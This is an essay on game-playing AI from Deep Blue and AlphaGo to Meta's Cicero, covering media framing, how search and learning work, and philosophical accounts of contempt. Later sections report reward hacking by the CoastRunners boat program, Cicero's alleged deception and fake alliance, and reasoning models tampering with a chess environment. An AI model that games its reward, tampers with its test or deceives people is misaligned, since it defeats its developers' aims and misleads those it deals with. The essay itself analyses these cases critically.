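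A week after the match, Saletan (1997), a writer for the online magazine *Slate*, ranked twenty reactions to it by sophistication. He put the belief that computers are conquering us at the bottom, calling it the crudest and the most common. The reply that Deep Blue is a fancy calculator came just above it. The view that chess is a poor test of intelligence came halfway up, on the grounds that chess has a small board, clear rules and a single goal, unlike running for office or writing a novel. Saletan thought this insight separated the intelligent commentators from the rest, but he ranked the view that intelligence is a poor test of superiority higher still. Telephone operators were more intelligent than computers, yet AT&T had used computers to eliminate 85 per cent of their jobs.

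Saletan's list is partly a joke, and "most common" is one journalist's impression, but it is a useful record of what people were saying in 1997. It includes conquest and the loss of jobs, but none of the twenty reactions describes the machine as looking down on the man it beat. The closest is the *New York Times*'s admiration for the machine's unshakable calm.

Many of the dissenters found the result trivial. The *Los Angeles Times* asked whether Deep Blue could get a joke, and the talk-show hosts David Letterman and Jay Leno pointed out that it could not jump over a fence or go on a date. Schaeffer and Plaat called the win an important milestone in artificial intelligence, but minor compared with the practical problems researchers were trying to solve. They also accused the press of creating "the false image of a technological monster". They were computer scientists who worked on games,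 so they had some reason to protect both the achievement and the field's reputation.

Many people called chess easy only after a computer had won at it, which is suspicious. Before the match, most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. Once a machine can do something, people deny that it takes intelligence, a habit researchers call the AI effect. In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) finds the same habit among academic critics of AI, with AlphaGo as one of his examples.

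The forecast still looked wrong in 2007, when Hoekenga wrote that no computer could do any of the other things on Kasparov's list. According to a retrospective on Bunk, a history website, it seemed in 1997 that computers would soon beat people at everything, with IBM in the lead, but Deep Blue was the last triumph of hand-written programs, which neural networks then displaced. Computers have since learned to write passable prose and much else, so the forecasters of 1997 were partly right. But the programs that do this descend from neural networks, not from Deep Blue's method, so neither Deep Blue's victory nor its narrowness was good evidence of whether such machines were coming.

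### Watson and the overlords

By IBM's next major public match, in February 2011, the rise-of-the-machines story was familiar enough for a contestant to joke about it. Watson played *Jeopardy!* against the two most successful players in the show's history, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. This time no engineer sat at the table. A screen showing a glowing globe stood between the two men, and a synthetic voice gave the answers. Jennings could no longer win going into the last question. He wrote the correct answer and added underneath, "I for one welcome our new computer overlords."

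The line comes from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*. A newsreader sees ordinary ants floating close to a camera on a spacecraft, mistakes them for giants and immediately offers his services to Earth's new insect overlords. The original joke was about a journalist misreading a television picture as an invasion, so it suited the occasion better than most people who repeated the line probably noticed.

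Jennings was pretending to surrender on behalf of mankind. The joke is funny only if nobody believes that a quiz program is about to take power, but it doesn't show that people had stopped worrying about machines. Jennings himself took the threat to jobs seriously, and wrote in an essay for *Slate* the same week that he expected Watson to make other jobs redundant besides quiz contestant.

### AlphaGo as a partner

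*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares accounts of IBM's 1997 match and Google DeepMind's 2016 match against Lee Se-dol in newspapers, specialist magazines, biographies, live broadcasts and documentaries. According to Bory, IBM and the broadcasters presented the 1997 match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike player made of hardware, while DeepMind and the media presented the 2016 match as fruitful cooperation with a new kind of AI that was software, transparent and not humanlike. Bory argues that both companies used the drama of a game to advertise what was new about their product, and that talk of beauty and trust can make people readier to accept AI in everyday life.

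The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because IBM both promoted the rivalry and disowned it. During the 1996 match, IBM said on its website that the event was "not about competition between people and machines", and C. J. Tan, the head of the Deep Blue team, said that the 1997 victory showed what technology could do for man. Yet in 1997 the same website carried a commentator's remark that Kasparov saw himself as the "last man standing". IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, joked that the match was between the world's best chess player and Garry Kasparov. The word "transparent" also describes DeepMind's message better than its program, since AlphaGo's developers could not directly see why it preferred a move.

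DeepMind behaved more like a host than a challenger. It gave AlphaGo's million-dollar prize to charities, including UNICEF, and to Go organisations, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. When AlphaGo was two games up, a commentator at the University of British Columbia described the elation of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as "tactful". The press still reported a contest. Seven English-language headlines on a list that the American Go Association published after the first game all announce a victory or a defeat. None mentions mankind's last stand, and six name Google.

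Some observers, however, did find AlphaGo humanlike. Carchidi (2022) recalls in *Do submarines swim?* that the result shocked observers because it seemed to show that a machine had reached or surpassed human-like intelligence. Commentators also kept basing forecasts on the result, though some did not predict a revolt. An opinion piece in The Conversation (2016) dismissed killer robots and warned instead of online agents as clever as AlphaGo that would watch people, infer their aims and use what they learned to steer them. That would be a mild form of domination.

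The Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, according to researchers who compared coverage of the program and its match with Lee by counting frames and reading the articles closely. They attribute this to cultural differences and different understandings of Go. The counts can show that the coverage differed but not why, because the two countries also differ in other ways, including how their newspapers work and what their readers already know about the game. American newspapers had to introduce Go along with AlphaGo, while many Chinese readers could follow the moves.

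A machine can be an opponent without being a threat, as it was in the match of May 2017, which the Chinese player Ke Jie lost. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) says Ke, then ranked first in the world, had the "monumental task" of representing humanity's superiority to AI. Gu Li, a former number one, put Ke's chance of winning even one of the three games at 10 per cent, and fans joked that Ke would have to unplug the machine. Ke also represented China. Caixin Global's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ's Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) attributes the public's interest partly to national pride, because Go comes from China but for decades most champions had come from South Korea and Japan. After Ke's second defeat, a reporter from the state's English-language news channel set off a quarrel over language that overshadowed the result. Both outlets write for readers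 abroad, so they are limited evidence of how the Chinese-language press covered the match.

### Who gained

IBM gained valuable publicity from the matches. Schaeffer and Plaat quote the company's claim that the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, had brought it more than $250 million in free advertising. Saletan reports that IBM spent about $5 million on the machine, the 1997 match and the prizes, while marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million, thirty times as much. Both figures are doubtful. Five million looks low for a project that had occupied a team for years. Estimates of publicity value are usually based on what the same coverage would have cost as advertising, so they measure attention rather than sales.

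IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game and reached a record the day after the match. Nobody can say how much of this often-quoted rise was due to chess, because American shares in general were rising strongly that year. The gain in reputation is easier to believe. Saletan thought Deep Blue had changed IBM's image from rusty to cutting-edge, and the company was selling the same line of computers to businesses to manage inventory and mailing lists.

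IBM needed journalists to publicise the matches, and journalists were interested in them as fights. But IBM also needed customers to be comfortable buying its machines, so it stressed that the technology would help with weather forecasts, drug research and finance. It had faced the same problem in the 1950s, when it was selling "electronic brains" to offices full of nervous clerks. It is impossible to tell from the coverage whether IBM planned for the press to make the machines seem threatening while the company reassured customers, but this worked to IBM's advantage.

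Newspapers gained readers. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis note that talk of conflict moved the matches from the chess columns to the general news, where a dry account of search methods would never have appeared. Kasparov, cast as humanity's defender against chess machines, gained as well. He received $400,000 for losing, and by the time of the 1996 match manufacturers had sold more than 100,000 chess computers under his name. Saletan repeats a less flattering description of him as a debugger for IBM.

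IBM gave Watson's winnings to charity and then spent years marketing the name to hospitals, with so little success that in 2022 it agreed to sell much of the health business. DeepMind had broader ambitions. The London Review of Books (2016) quotes Hassabis's plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and reports that DeepMind had already used an algorithm to reduce the electricity needed to cool one of Google's data centres. A company that hopes to put its software everywhere has good reason to present it as a partner. Google may have had another reason to do so in 2017, since its search engine had been absent from mainland China for seven years and the match gave it a rare chance to appear in public there.

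### The matches as tests

The matches were scientific tests as well as advertisements. Researchers had chosen chess as a test long before IBM saw any use in it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped in 1949 that solving chess would help researchers attack more significant problems. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, because it lets researchers study a large subject in a small, convenient form. Chess has fixed rules, a clear result and a rating system, so the scientists who built the machines could not decide for themselves whether they had succeeded. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body of American computer scientists, officiated at the 1997 match.

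A sponsor's interest doesn't change the score. Kasparov hinted that people had helped Deep Blue during the second game, but neither Hoekenga nor Schaeffer and Plaat found any evidence of this, and the day after the match IBM gave him the printouts he had demanded. The sponsor could, however, influence how much anyone learned from the result. Deep Blue's team had studied Kasparov's earlier games, but he had no chance to study the new machine's. He asked for a rematch and never got one, so the most famous test in computer chess was never repeated, and the machine no longer exists. DeepMind also retired AlphaGo, but it had described the program's design in *Nature* before Lee played his first game against it, and other groups used the description to build strong Go programs.

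## What game-playing systems do when they win

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published by Arthur Samuel in 1959, mentions in passing how his program handled wins and losses. It printed a report when it calculated that it could force a win, conceded when it calculated that it was going to lose, and tabulated some statistics about its play at the end of a game. Winning had no other effect, apart from changes to the program's scoring formula. This is because of how such programs choose a move, and the outline of that method changed little between Samuel's time and AlphaGo's.

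### Choosing a move

The program lists its legal moves, works out the position each would produce, lists the opponent's legal replies, and continues this way for several steps. Programmers call this look-ahead and call the branching set of possibilities a tree. The program can rarely follow the tree to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that exploring every path in checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second. So the program stops early and scores each position it has reached. This score, called an evaluation, is higher when the position is better for the program.

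Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the program stops there. The scores might be these:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst case for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| C | −1 | +6 | −1 |

The highest score in the table is +8, but the program can get it only if the opponent helps. After A, a competent opponent would choose the second reply and leave the program with −5. The program therefore values each move at the lowest score the opponent can force, and then plays the move with the highest value, which is B at +2. In symbols, it picks the move m that maximises

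min over r of e(m, r)

where e(m, r) is the evaluation after move m and reply r. This is the minimax rule: the opponent minimises the score and the program maximises it. In a deeper tree, the program applies the same two steps repeatedly, working back from the last positions to the first.

The program can also skip some replies. Once it has calculated that B is worth +2 and that one reply to C leaves −1, it doesn't need to check the other reply, because C cannot beat B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search further ahead in the same time.

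Minimax is a rule for working back through the tree of possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will always do whatever is worst for the program. This assumption is part of the calculation and doesn't reflect suspicion. In Samuel's program, the same formula scored both sides' moves during look-ahead, so the "opponent" in the tree was in effect the program itself with the signs reversed. The calculation included nothing about Robert Nealey or anyone else who might play the program.

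### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel's evaluation was mainly a weighted sum,

score = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

in which each x measured how far the program was ahead in some respect, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w determined how much that counted. He tried two ways of improving the program's play through experience.

One of Samuel's methods was to have the program save positions from its games, together with the scores that look-ahead had given them. If it later reached a saved position at the end of a three-move look-ahead, the stored score took account of three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played the opening very well, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

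The other way was to have the program adjust the weights. Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta, that played each other. Beta kept the same formula throughout a game, while Alpha revised its own after each move by comparing an earlier score with a later one. Suppose Alpha scores a position at 2, and one move later its look-ahead gives 6. The first score was probably too low, so Alpha should give more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. Alpha kept a record of which features tended to agree with these corrections and set its weights accordingly. It also dropped features that seemed useless and replaced them from a reserve list. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated this as a sign that Alpha's revisions were not working and set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

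Samuel saw that Alpha, which learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones, could do so perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with playing well. He prevented this by fixing one term, the advantage in pieces, so that learning could not change it. That term also set the program's goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and improved at it with practice.

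Samuel even had to add a rule to make the program finish off an opponent. With two kings against one, nearly every move still leads to a win eventually, so a program that checks only whether it is winning can keep moving indefinitely without finishing the game. Samuel had the program reduce the size of a score slightly for each step of look-ahead, so that it chose the quickest win when it was ahead and the longest delay when it was behind. The same adjustment produced both behaviors, though an opponent might have taken the first for ruthlessness and the second for stubbornness.

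In its first series of 28 games, Alpha, Samuel's checkers program, improved from extremely poor to better than average, although good amateurs who played it partway through called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to beat the person who wrote its program in eight or ten hours of play, as his did. He later improved the program's memory and search and trained it on published games, adjusting it to choose the experts' moves as often as possible. Even then, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it could not outplay masters.

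### What Deep Blue added

Deep Blue used the same basic method as Samuel's program, on far more powerful hardware. It had 30 processors controlling 480 chips built only for chess (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few moves to the chips. Each chip could generate moves and evaluate positions in its own circuits.

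By its team's measurements, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second over the longer searches of the 1997 match, with a peak of 330 million. It reached nearly 200 million in quiet positions and about 100 million when there were long sequences of threats and forced replies. The usual figure for its speed is 200 million, which design slides from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, give as the average. In three minutes it could examine every line of play to a depth of about twelve moves, six by each side, and it followed forcing lines further. Kasparov could look at about two positions a second, according to an estimate repeated in The Ringer's *Deep You*.

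The main change to Deep Blue after Kasparov won in 1996 was in how it evaluated positions, not in its speed. The team had decided that the search was already good enough, and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation. The number of features it could recognise rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, including the safety of the king and pieces with nowhere to go. Some of the new features dealt with weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. People did much of the work of adjusting Deep Blue's weights, with help from software tools and a grandmaster, whereas Samuel's program had adjusted its own.

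The designers also had Kasparov in mind when they made the search concentrate on forcing lines, because he was known for complicated attacks. Any understanding of Kasparov that went into Deep Blue came from them. During a game, the machine searched positions, which required no information about its opponent.

### What AlphaGo changed

Go was too large for this approach. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. It is also hard to tell who is winning in Go by adding up features of the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with both difficulties by using neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights.

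A policy network reduced the number of moves to consider by assigning a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move before the end. Training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it had won. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

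A value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. When the team used many positions from the same game, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search made up of thousands of simulated lines of play. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the largest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The other was a bonus proportional to

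P/(1 + N)

where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried nine times gets 0.4/10, or 0.04, while an untried move with P = 0.1 gets 0.1. If their averages are similar, the search tries the neglected move next. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, partly random game played from there to the end, and used the answer to update every move on the way. After the last simulation it played the move it had tried most often.

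Samuel's program had already done much of this, including learning from experts' moves and playing against a version of itself. But Samuel chose the features his program could use, while AlphaGo's networks developed most of theirs in training. AlphaZero, a successor that DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. The Ringer reports that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions for every 70 million Stockfish examined.

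### Half a point against Ke Jie

On 23 May 2017 AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest margin possible. AlphaGo moved second and so started with 7½ points of komi, the compensation Go gives the second player, as VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) explains. Every game in the match against Lee Se-dol the year before ended when one side resigned, so none had a final margin.

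AlphaGo's reward is enough to explain why it beat Ke Jie by only half a point. Demis Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo always tries to maximise its probability of winning, not the size of the win. Andy Okun, who reported from the match for American Go players, wrote that AlphaGo "let" Ke get that close. The word is natural, since a person who beats a weaker player by half a point may be sparing his feelings or toying with him, but it suggests that AlphaGo made a decision about Ke.

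Suppose AlphaGo has to choose between a move with a 99 per cent chance of winning by half a point and another with a 95 per cent chance of winning by twenty. The reward is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, so a move that wins with probability p is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. The safe move is worth 0.98 and the ambitious one 0.90. AlphaGo plays the safe move, and the twenty points do not appear anywhere in the calculation.

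A program that maximised its expected margin would make the opposite choice. If its losses were as large as its wins, the safe move would be worth 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.49 points, and the ambitious one 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20, or 18. Go programs used to work much like this. Chen (2004) observed that they had almost always tried to maximise territory, which would make sense for players gambling at a dollar a point, and argued that in a tournament they should maximise the chance of winning. A territory-maximising program of AlphaGo's strength would probably have beaten Ke by more, and its apparent mercilessness, like AlphaGo's apparent mercy, would have come from its objective.

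AlphaGo also had nothing like Samuel's subtraction to make it win sooner. Once it was safely ahead, it could give up points without penalty, as long as each concession made the win a little more certain.

The same objective explains why AlphaGo sometimes played badly when it was losing. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* describes how the program would make threats that any competent player could answer. Its search also considered replies that ignored the threat, so it counted some chance that the threat would work. When every sound move was probably losing, that chance could be enough for the program to choose the threat. In a human player this would look like desperation. A programmer could reduce the behavior by adjusting the komi during the search, so that the program calculated as if the game were still close.

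A human, Wang Sicong, mocked Ke after the first game. According to The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy* (2017), Wang, the son of a Chinese property billionaire, asked Ke on social media where his cockiness had gone, and other users roundly condemned Wang for it.

### What the programs lacked

AlphaGo could not act outside the game. Its policy network had an output for each point on the board, and its search chose among legal moves. More training would have improved its moves but would not have added an output for sending an email or buying a second computer. Deep Blue's chips could likewise produce only chess moves.

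AlphaGo also had no aim once a game was over. Its reward depended only on the final position, so nothing that happened later could change it. The program gained no reward from being admired or feared, playing again or staying switched on. When DeepMind retired it on the day of Ke's third defeat, Hassabis and Silver (2017) promised a teaching tool in *AlphaGo's next move*, with Ke as the first collaborator, and began publishing fifty games the program had played against itself. People decided to retire AlphaGo, as they had with Deep Blue, and neither program had an objective that could conflict with that decision.

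These two limits follow from the design, and greater skill at Go would not have removed them. But they apply only to particular programs, since a developer can connect the same learning method to a robot, a bank account or a weapon, and can define a reward that depends on what happens over years.

The programs also had no representation of the opponent as a person, which was due as much to the games as to the programs' design. In chess and Go, both players can see everything on the board, and a sufficiently good move works against anybody, so the best program doesn't need to take into account who it is playing. That changes in games where players hide what they know or intend, or have to persuade each other. In 2018 the novelist and computer scientist Zachary Mason told The Ringer that people would dominate games requiring complex communication and language for the foreseeable future, a prediction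 that held for only about four years.

### The boat that did not finish the race

Even inside a game, a program may pursue something other than what its developers intended. In 2016 OpenAI, an American AI company, trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the developers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

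OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that played a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

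DeepMind (2020) explains this as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving a program small rewards along the way to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best. In its simplest form, the safe way to add them is to give every position a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and reward the program only for changes in that number. A boat that circles then loses on one half of the lap whatever it gained on the other, so it earns no net reward. When the rewards come from targets that keep reappearing, the boat collects three of them on every lap and can go round for ever.

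The boat program was better than people by the only measure it had. It had no notion of a race, so the burning boat could not have been a joke at the race's expense. AlphaGo avoided a mismatch between measure and goal because its developers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. Most tasks outside games have no such rule. OpenAI likewise concludes that specifying exactly what we want is often difficult or infeasible, so developers use an imperfect measure that is easy to calculate.

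### Cicero and its allies

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, comes closer to the rise-of-the-machines story because it wins partly by influencing people. It plays *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to do well, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

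Cicero, the system described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), combines a language model, which generates text, with a planning system. Meta's explanation, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, is roughly that Cicero uses the conversation so far to predict what every player will do this turn and what the others expect Cicero to do. It then repeatedly revises these predictions, looking for choices that would bring better results given what the others will probably do, without moving too far from the original predictions. The language model writes messages to support the resulting plan.

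Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game. According to *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a summary of the research, the other players took it for a human in every game.

Meta wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. This is plausible because Cicero makes a new plan every turn, so it can promise support it plans to give, then attack two turns later after the plan changes. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, called Cicero ruthless but suggested that it had learned to be more honest over time, as strong human players do. Goff co-wrote the paper, so his opinion isn't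 independent. *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, an outside article in The Conversation, also describes Cicero as almost entirely honest and suggests that people could use this to beat it.

Critics, by contrast, describe Cicero as deceptive. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that have learned to mislead people, calls it "an expert liar". It reports that Cicero betrayed other players and also planned in advance to build a fake alliance with one of them to trick that player. Earlier, as soon as the Cicero research came out, Popular Science ran an article titled *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*.

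Some of this disagreement is about what to count. A player can be truthful in nearly every message and still win through one well-timed lie, so "almost entirely honest" and "capable of deceit" can both be true. The main dispute is about the fake alliance. A change of plan can explain a broken promise, but not a promise that was already false when Cicero made it. Cicero calculates a plan before it writes, so anyone with its records can compare the plan with the message, whereas with a human player we could only guess which had happened. If the critics are right about the timing, Meta's account fails for that case, even if it holds for most others.

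Neither account requires Cicero to have any feelings about the people it misled. It had a model of what they believed and intended, which AlphaGo never had of Ke Jie, and it used this model to win territory. The model still fell far short of representing them as people with lives outside the game, and Cicero could only send messages and move pieces. But its skill is more worrying than skill at Go, which is useless off the board, because working out what someone believes and writing the message that will get them to cooperate would be useful almost anywhere. Meta quotes Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, as calling the program a true breakthrough for cooperative AI. This was fair, because cooperating with people and manipulating them draw on much the same knowledge of them.

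### Language models at the board

Unlike the systems above, a general language model can play games that nobody built it to play. Its developers first train it to predict text, including rulebooks, game records and a great deal of commentary, and then to follow instructions. When it plays chess, it gets the goal of winning from a written request. Because it can write anything, it can answer with a good move, an illegal move, an apology or a taunt. If its developers also let it operate a computer, it can affect more than the chessboard.

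In 2025 Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, reported that some reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) tampered with a chess environment instead of playing on. AlphaGo could not have done this because it could only place stones. The boat program is a closer comparison because it also got its result in a way its developers had not intended, although, unlike these models, it stayed within the rules of its game.

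The finding fits badly with the claim that winners rule. A system that can beat its opponent on the board has little reason to tamper, so a losing player is more likely to do it. An instruction to win, a way of acting on something besides the board and too little weight on the rules would be enough to explain the tampering, without contempt or a wish for power. This is also a single result from an artificial test, in which some models tampered and others played on.

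### From game programs to general agents

The narrow programs refute the version of the rise-of-the-machines story in which superiority at a task is enough to turn a machine against people. Between Samuel's first learning program and AlphaZero, machines went from better-than-average amateurs to players far stronger than any human, but they gained no new aims and no power outside the game. If superiority alone produced a wish to rule, some trace of it should have appeared by now.

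The harmless record of game-playing systems is weaker evidence about general agents than it may seem, and more games will not strengthen it. AlphaGo could not have seized anything after beating Ke Jie, whatever was happening in its networks, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about a system that could. An agent that can use a computer, pursue a task for weeks and predict how people will react partly or wholly lacks the limits that made the game programs harmless, so something else would have to make it safe.

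Some of what the programs did may still carry over to systems outside games. The boat program pursued the score it was given rather than the race its developers had imagined, and an agent with a badly chosen measure of success could do the same with much more at stake. AlphaGo, which won a game by half a point, would give up twenty points for a slightly better chance of winning, because it valued only the win. This does the opponent no harm in Go, since the points are worth nothing after the game. An agent that worked the same way outside a game would give up anything its objective left out to become slightly more certain of achieving that objective, and some of those things might matter a great deal to people.

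## Whether a winning machine can hold people in contempt

AlphaGo had no representation of Ke Jie when it beat him, so it could not have looked down on him. Whether any machine could hold people in contempt depends on what contempt is, and several philosophers have defined it in enough detail to check whether a machine meets their definitions.

### What contempt requires

*Contempt as a Moral Attitude* (Mason, 2003) begins with a marriage in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*. Camille comes to believe that her husband Paul, a writer, is letting a film producer pursue her to keep the producer's favour. She shuns Paul, whom she calls "not a man", and won't tell him why.

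Mason takes this to mean that Paul has fallen short of an ideal of how a person should be. Camille has to endorse the ideal, though she need not live up to it herself. She also has to find Paul's presence painful and turn away from him, since a person can believe that someone is worthless without feeling contempt. Contempt is usually directed at a person, whereas resentment is directed at an act. Someone who curses a roommate's sloppiness may only resent the mess, but someone who curses "that slob" probably feels contempt. In a later commentary, Mason agrees that contempt lasts longer than basic emotions and involves more complex appraisals.

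Macalester Bell, who also defends contempt as sometimes justified, gives a similar account in her 2013 book *Hard Feelings*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks contempt is directed at the whole person, dismisses them as low in status by a standard the contemptuous person cares about, and leads to withdrawal. She also thinks it involves comparing oneself with the other person and judging them inferior. Mason disagrees about the comparison, because people can despise themselves.

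The rise-of-the-machines story assumes that the winning machine compares itself with people and scorns them because it is superior. On Mason's account, contempt doesn't require superiority. On Bell's, contemptuous people must at least believe they are superior, but nothing in her account makes superiority sufficient for contempt. A grandmaster can beat a child at chess without despising the child.

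### A chess engine's "contempt"

A chess engine has a few things that look a little like parts of contempt:

| Contempt requires | Nearest thing in a chess engine |
|---|---|
| An ideal of what a person should be | A formula or network that scores positions |
| Seeing someone as falling short of it | A low score for the opponent's position, whoever is playing |
| A view of the whole person | The opponent's moves in the current game |
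| A painful feeling and an urge to turn away | Nothing |
| Persistence | Stored analysis of positions, with no record of who reached them |

Many engines have also had a setting called "contempt". An engine normally scores a draw as 0. A user who expects a weak opponent can set the contempt to, for example, 0.2 pawns, and the engine will then score a draw as −0.2. It will then enter a slightly worse position that it scores at −0.1 rather than repeat moves for a draw.

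This setting is as close as an engine comes to ranking its opponent. But the low opinion is the user's, concerns only the opponent's chess, and lasts until someone changes the number. Camille also avoids Paul, whereas the engine avoids a draw so that it can keep playing its opponent.

An engine doesn't show people even what Bell calls passive contempt, in which the target is almost beneath notice. An aristocrat who ignores a servant still knows that the servant is a person and has ranked him. The engine is merely indifferent to its opponent, because it has no means of noticing people.

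The objection has more force against a program such as Cicero, which predicted what its human opponents would do and wrote messages to influence them. Even so, that behavior is less like contempt than like a stance Mason takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which we regard someone as a case to be managed or treated, without holding them answerable for anything. Contempt does hold people answerable, and in that respect it takes them more seriously than manipulation does.

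### Insults from a script

Roseman (2018), in *Rejecting the Unworthy*, describes contempt as a syndrome that includes thoughts, feelings, bodily changes, expressions, actions and goals. A machine can produce the outward signs without the rest. If it prints an insult, it has displayed contempt, whether or not it has any. People can also perceive contempt when a machine has displayed none, and that perception is evidence about the observer.

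Claude Shannon enjoyed such effects. *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) describes a chess machine at his home that moved the pieces with a three-fingered arm and made wry comments. Shannon also built a machine that played the board game Hex with a concealed unfair advantage. Its strategy was childishly simple, but it took an impressively long time to "think". A Harvard mathematician who lost to it was very upset until Shannon confessed.

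Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, studied what a machine's insults do to a human opponent. At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 people each played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each round, the player saw eight gates and chose one to attack. Each gate had a reward R, a penalty Y and a probability g that a guard stood behind it, so its expected value was

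U = R(1 − g) − gY

A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard was worth 5 points on average (¾ × 8 − ¼ × 4). The players learned their results only after the last round.

The robot made encouraging remarks to half the players and discouraging ones to the other half, regardless of how well they were playing. A program had prepared these remarks by filling in blanks in stock sentences, so that one player might hear "I have to say you are a great player" and another "I have to say you are a terrible player". It chose the words using film scripts and a dictionary that rates words by emotional tone. To turn praise into insult, the researchers only had to change a plus sign in its formula to a minus.

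The researchers used a number, λ, to measure how rationally people played. They assumed that a player chooses each gate with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the gate's value in points, and looked for the λ that best fitted the choices. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player chooses the best gate more often. The best fit was 0.58 for players who heard encouragement and 0.51 for those who heard discouragement. With those values, players would choose a gate worth one point more than another about 1.79 times as often in the first group and 1.67 times as often in the second.

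Roth and colleagues conclude that the discouraging remarks made people play less rationally, but the evidence is weak. They report no statistical test of the difference, and it was reversed in the first games of the participants who later played a second session (0.23 with encouragement and 0.39 with discouragement). Sixteen of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged ones. No group played against a silent robot, so even a real difference could mean that praise helped.

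The effect on mood is better supported. After the game, the players who had heard discouraging remarks were less happy than the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the remarks had no effect. One player said that the robot "kept making me doubt myself". Another disliked some of the remarks but did not blame the robot, because someone had programmed it that way. So a machine's insults can hurt people a little even when there is no attitude behind them, and even when some of those people know where the words came from.

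### Scorn in fiction and people as pets

The best-known scornful machine in fiction may feel hatred rather than contempt. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a war computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. It hates people because they made it conscious but gave it no way to live. Bell distinguishes hatred from contempt partly by how people act on them, since people seek out those they hate but withdraw from those they hold in contempt. AM can't leave its victims alone, whereas a machine that felt only contempt would presumably have lost interest in them.

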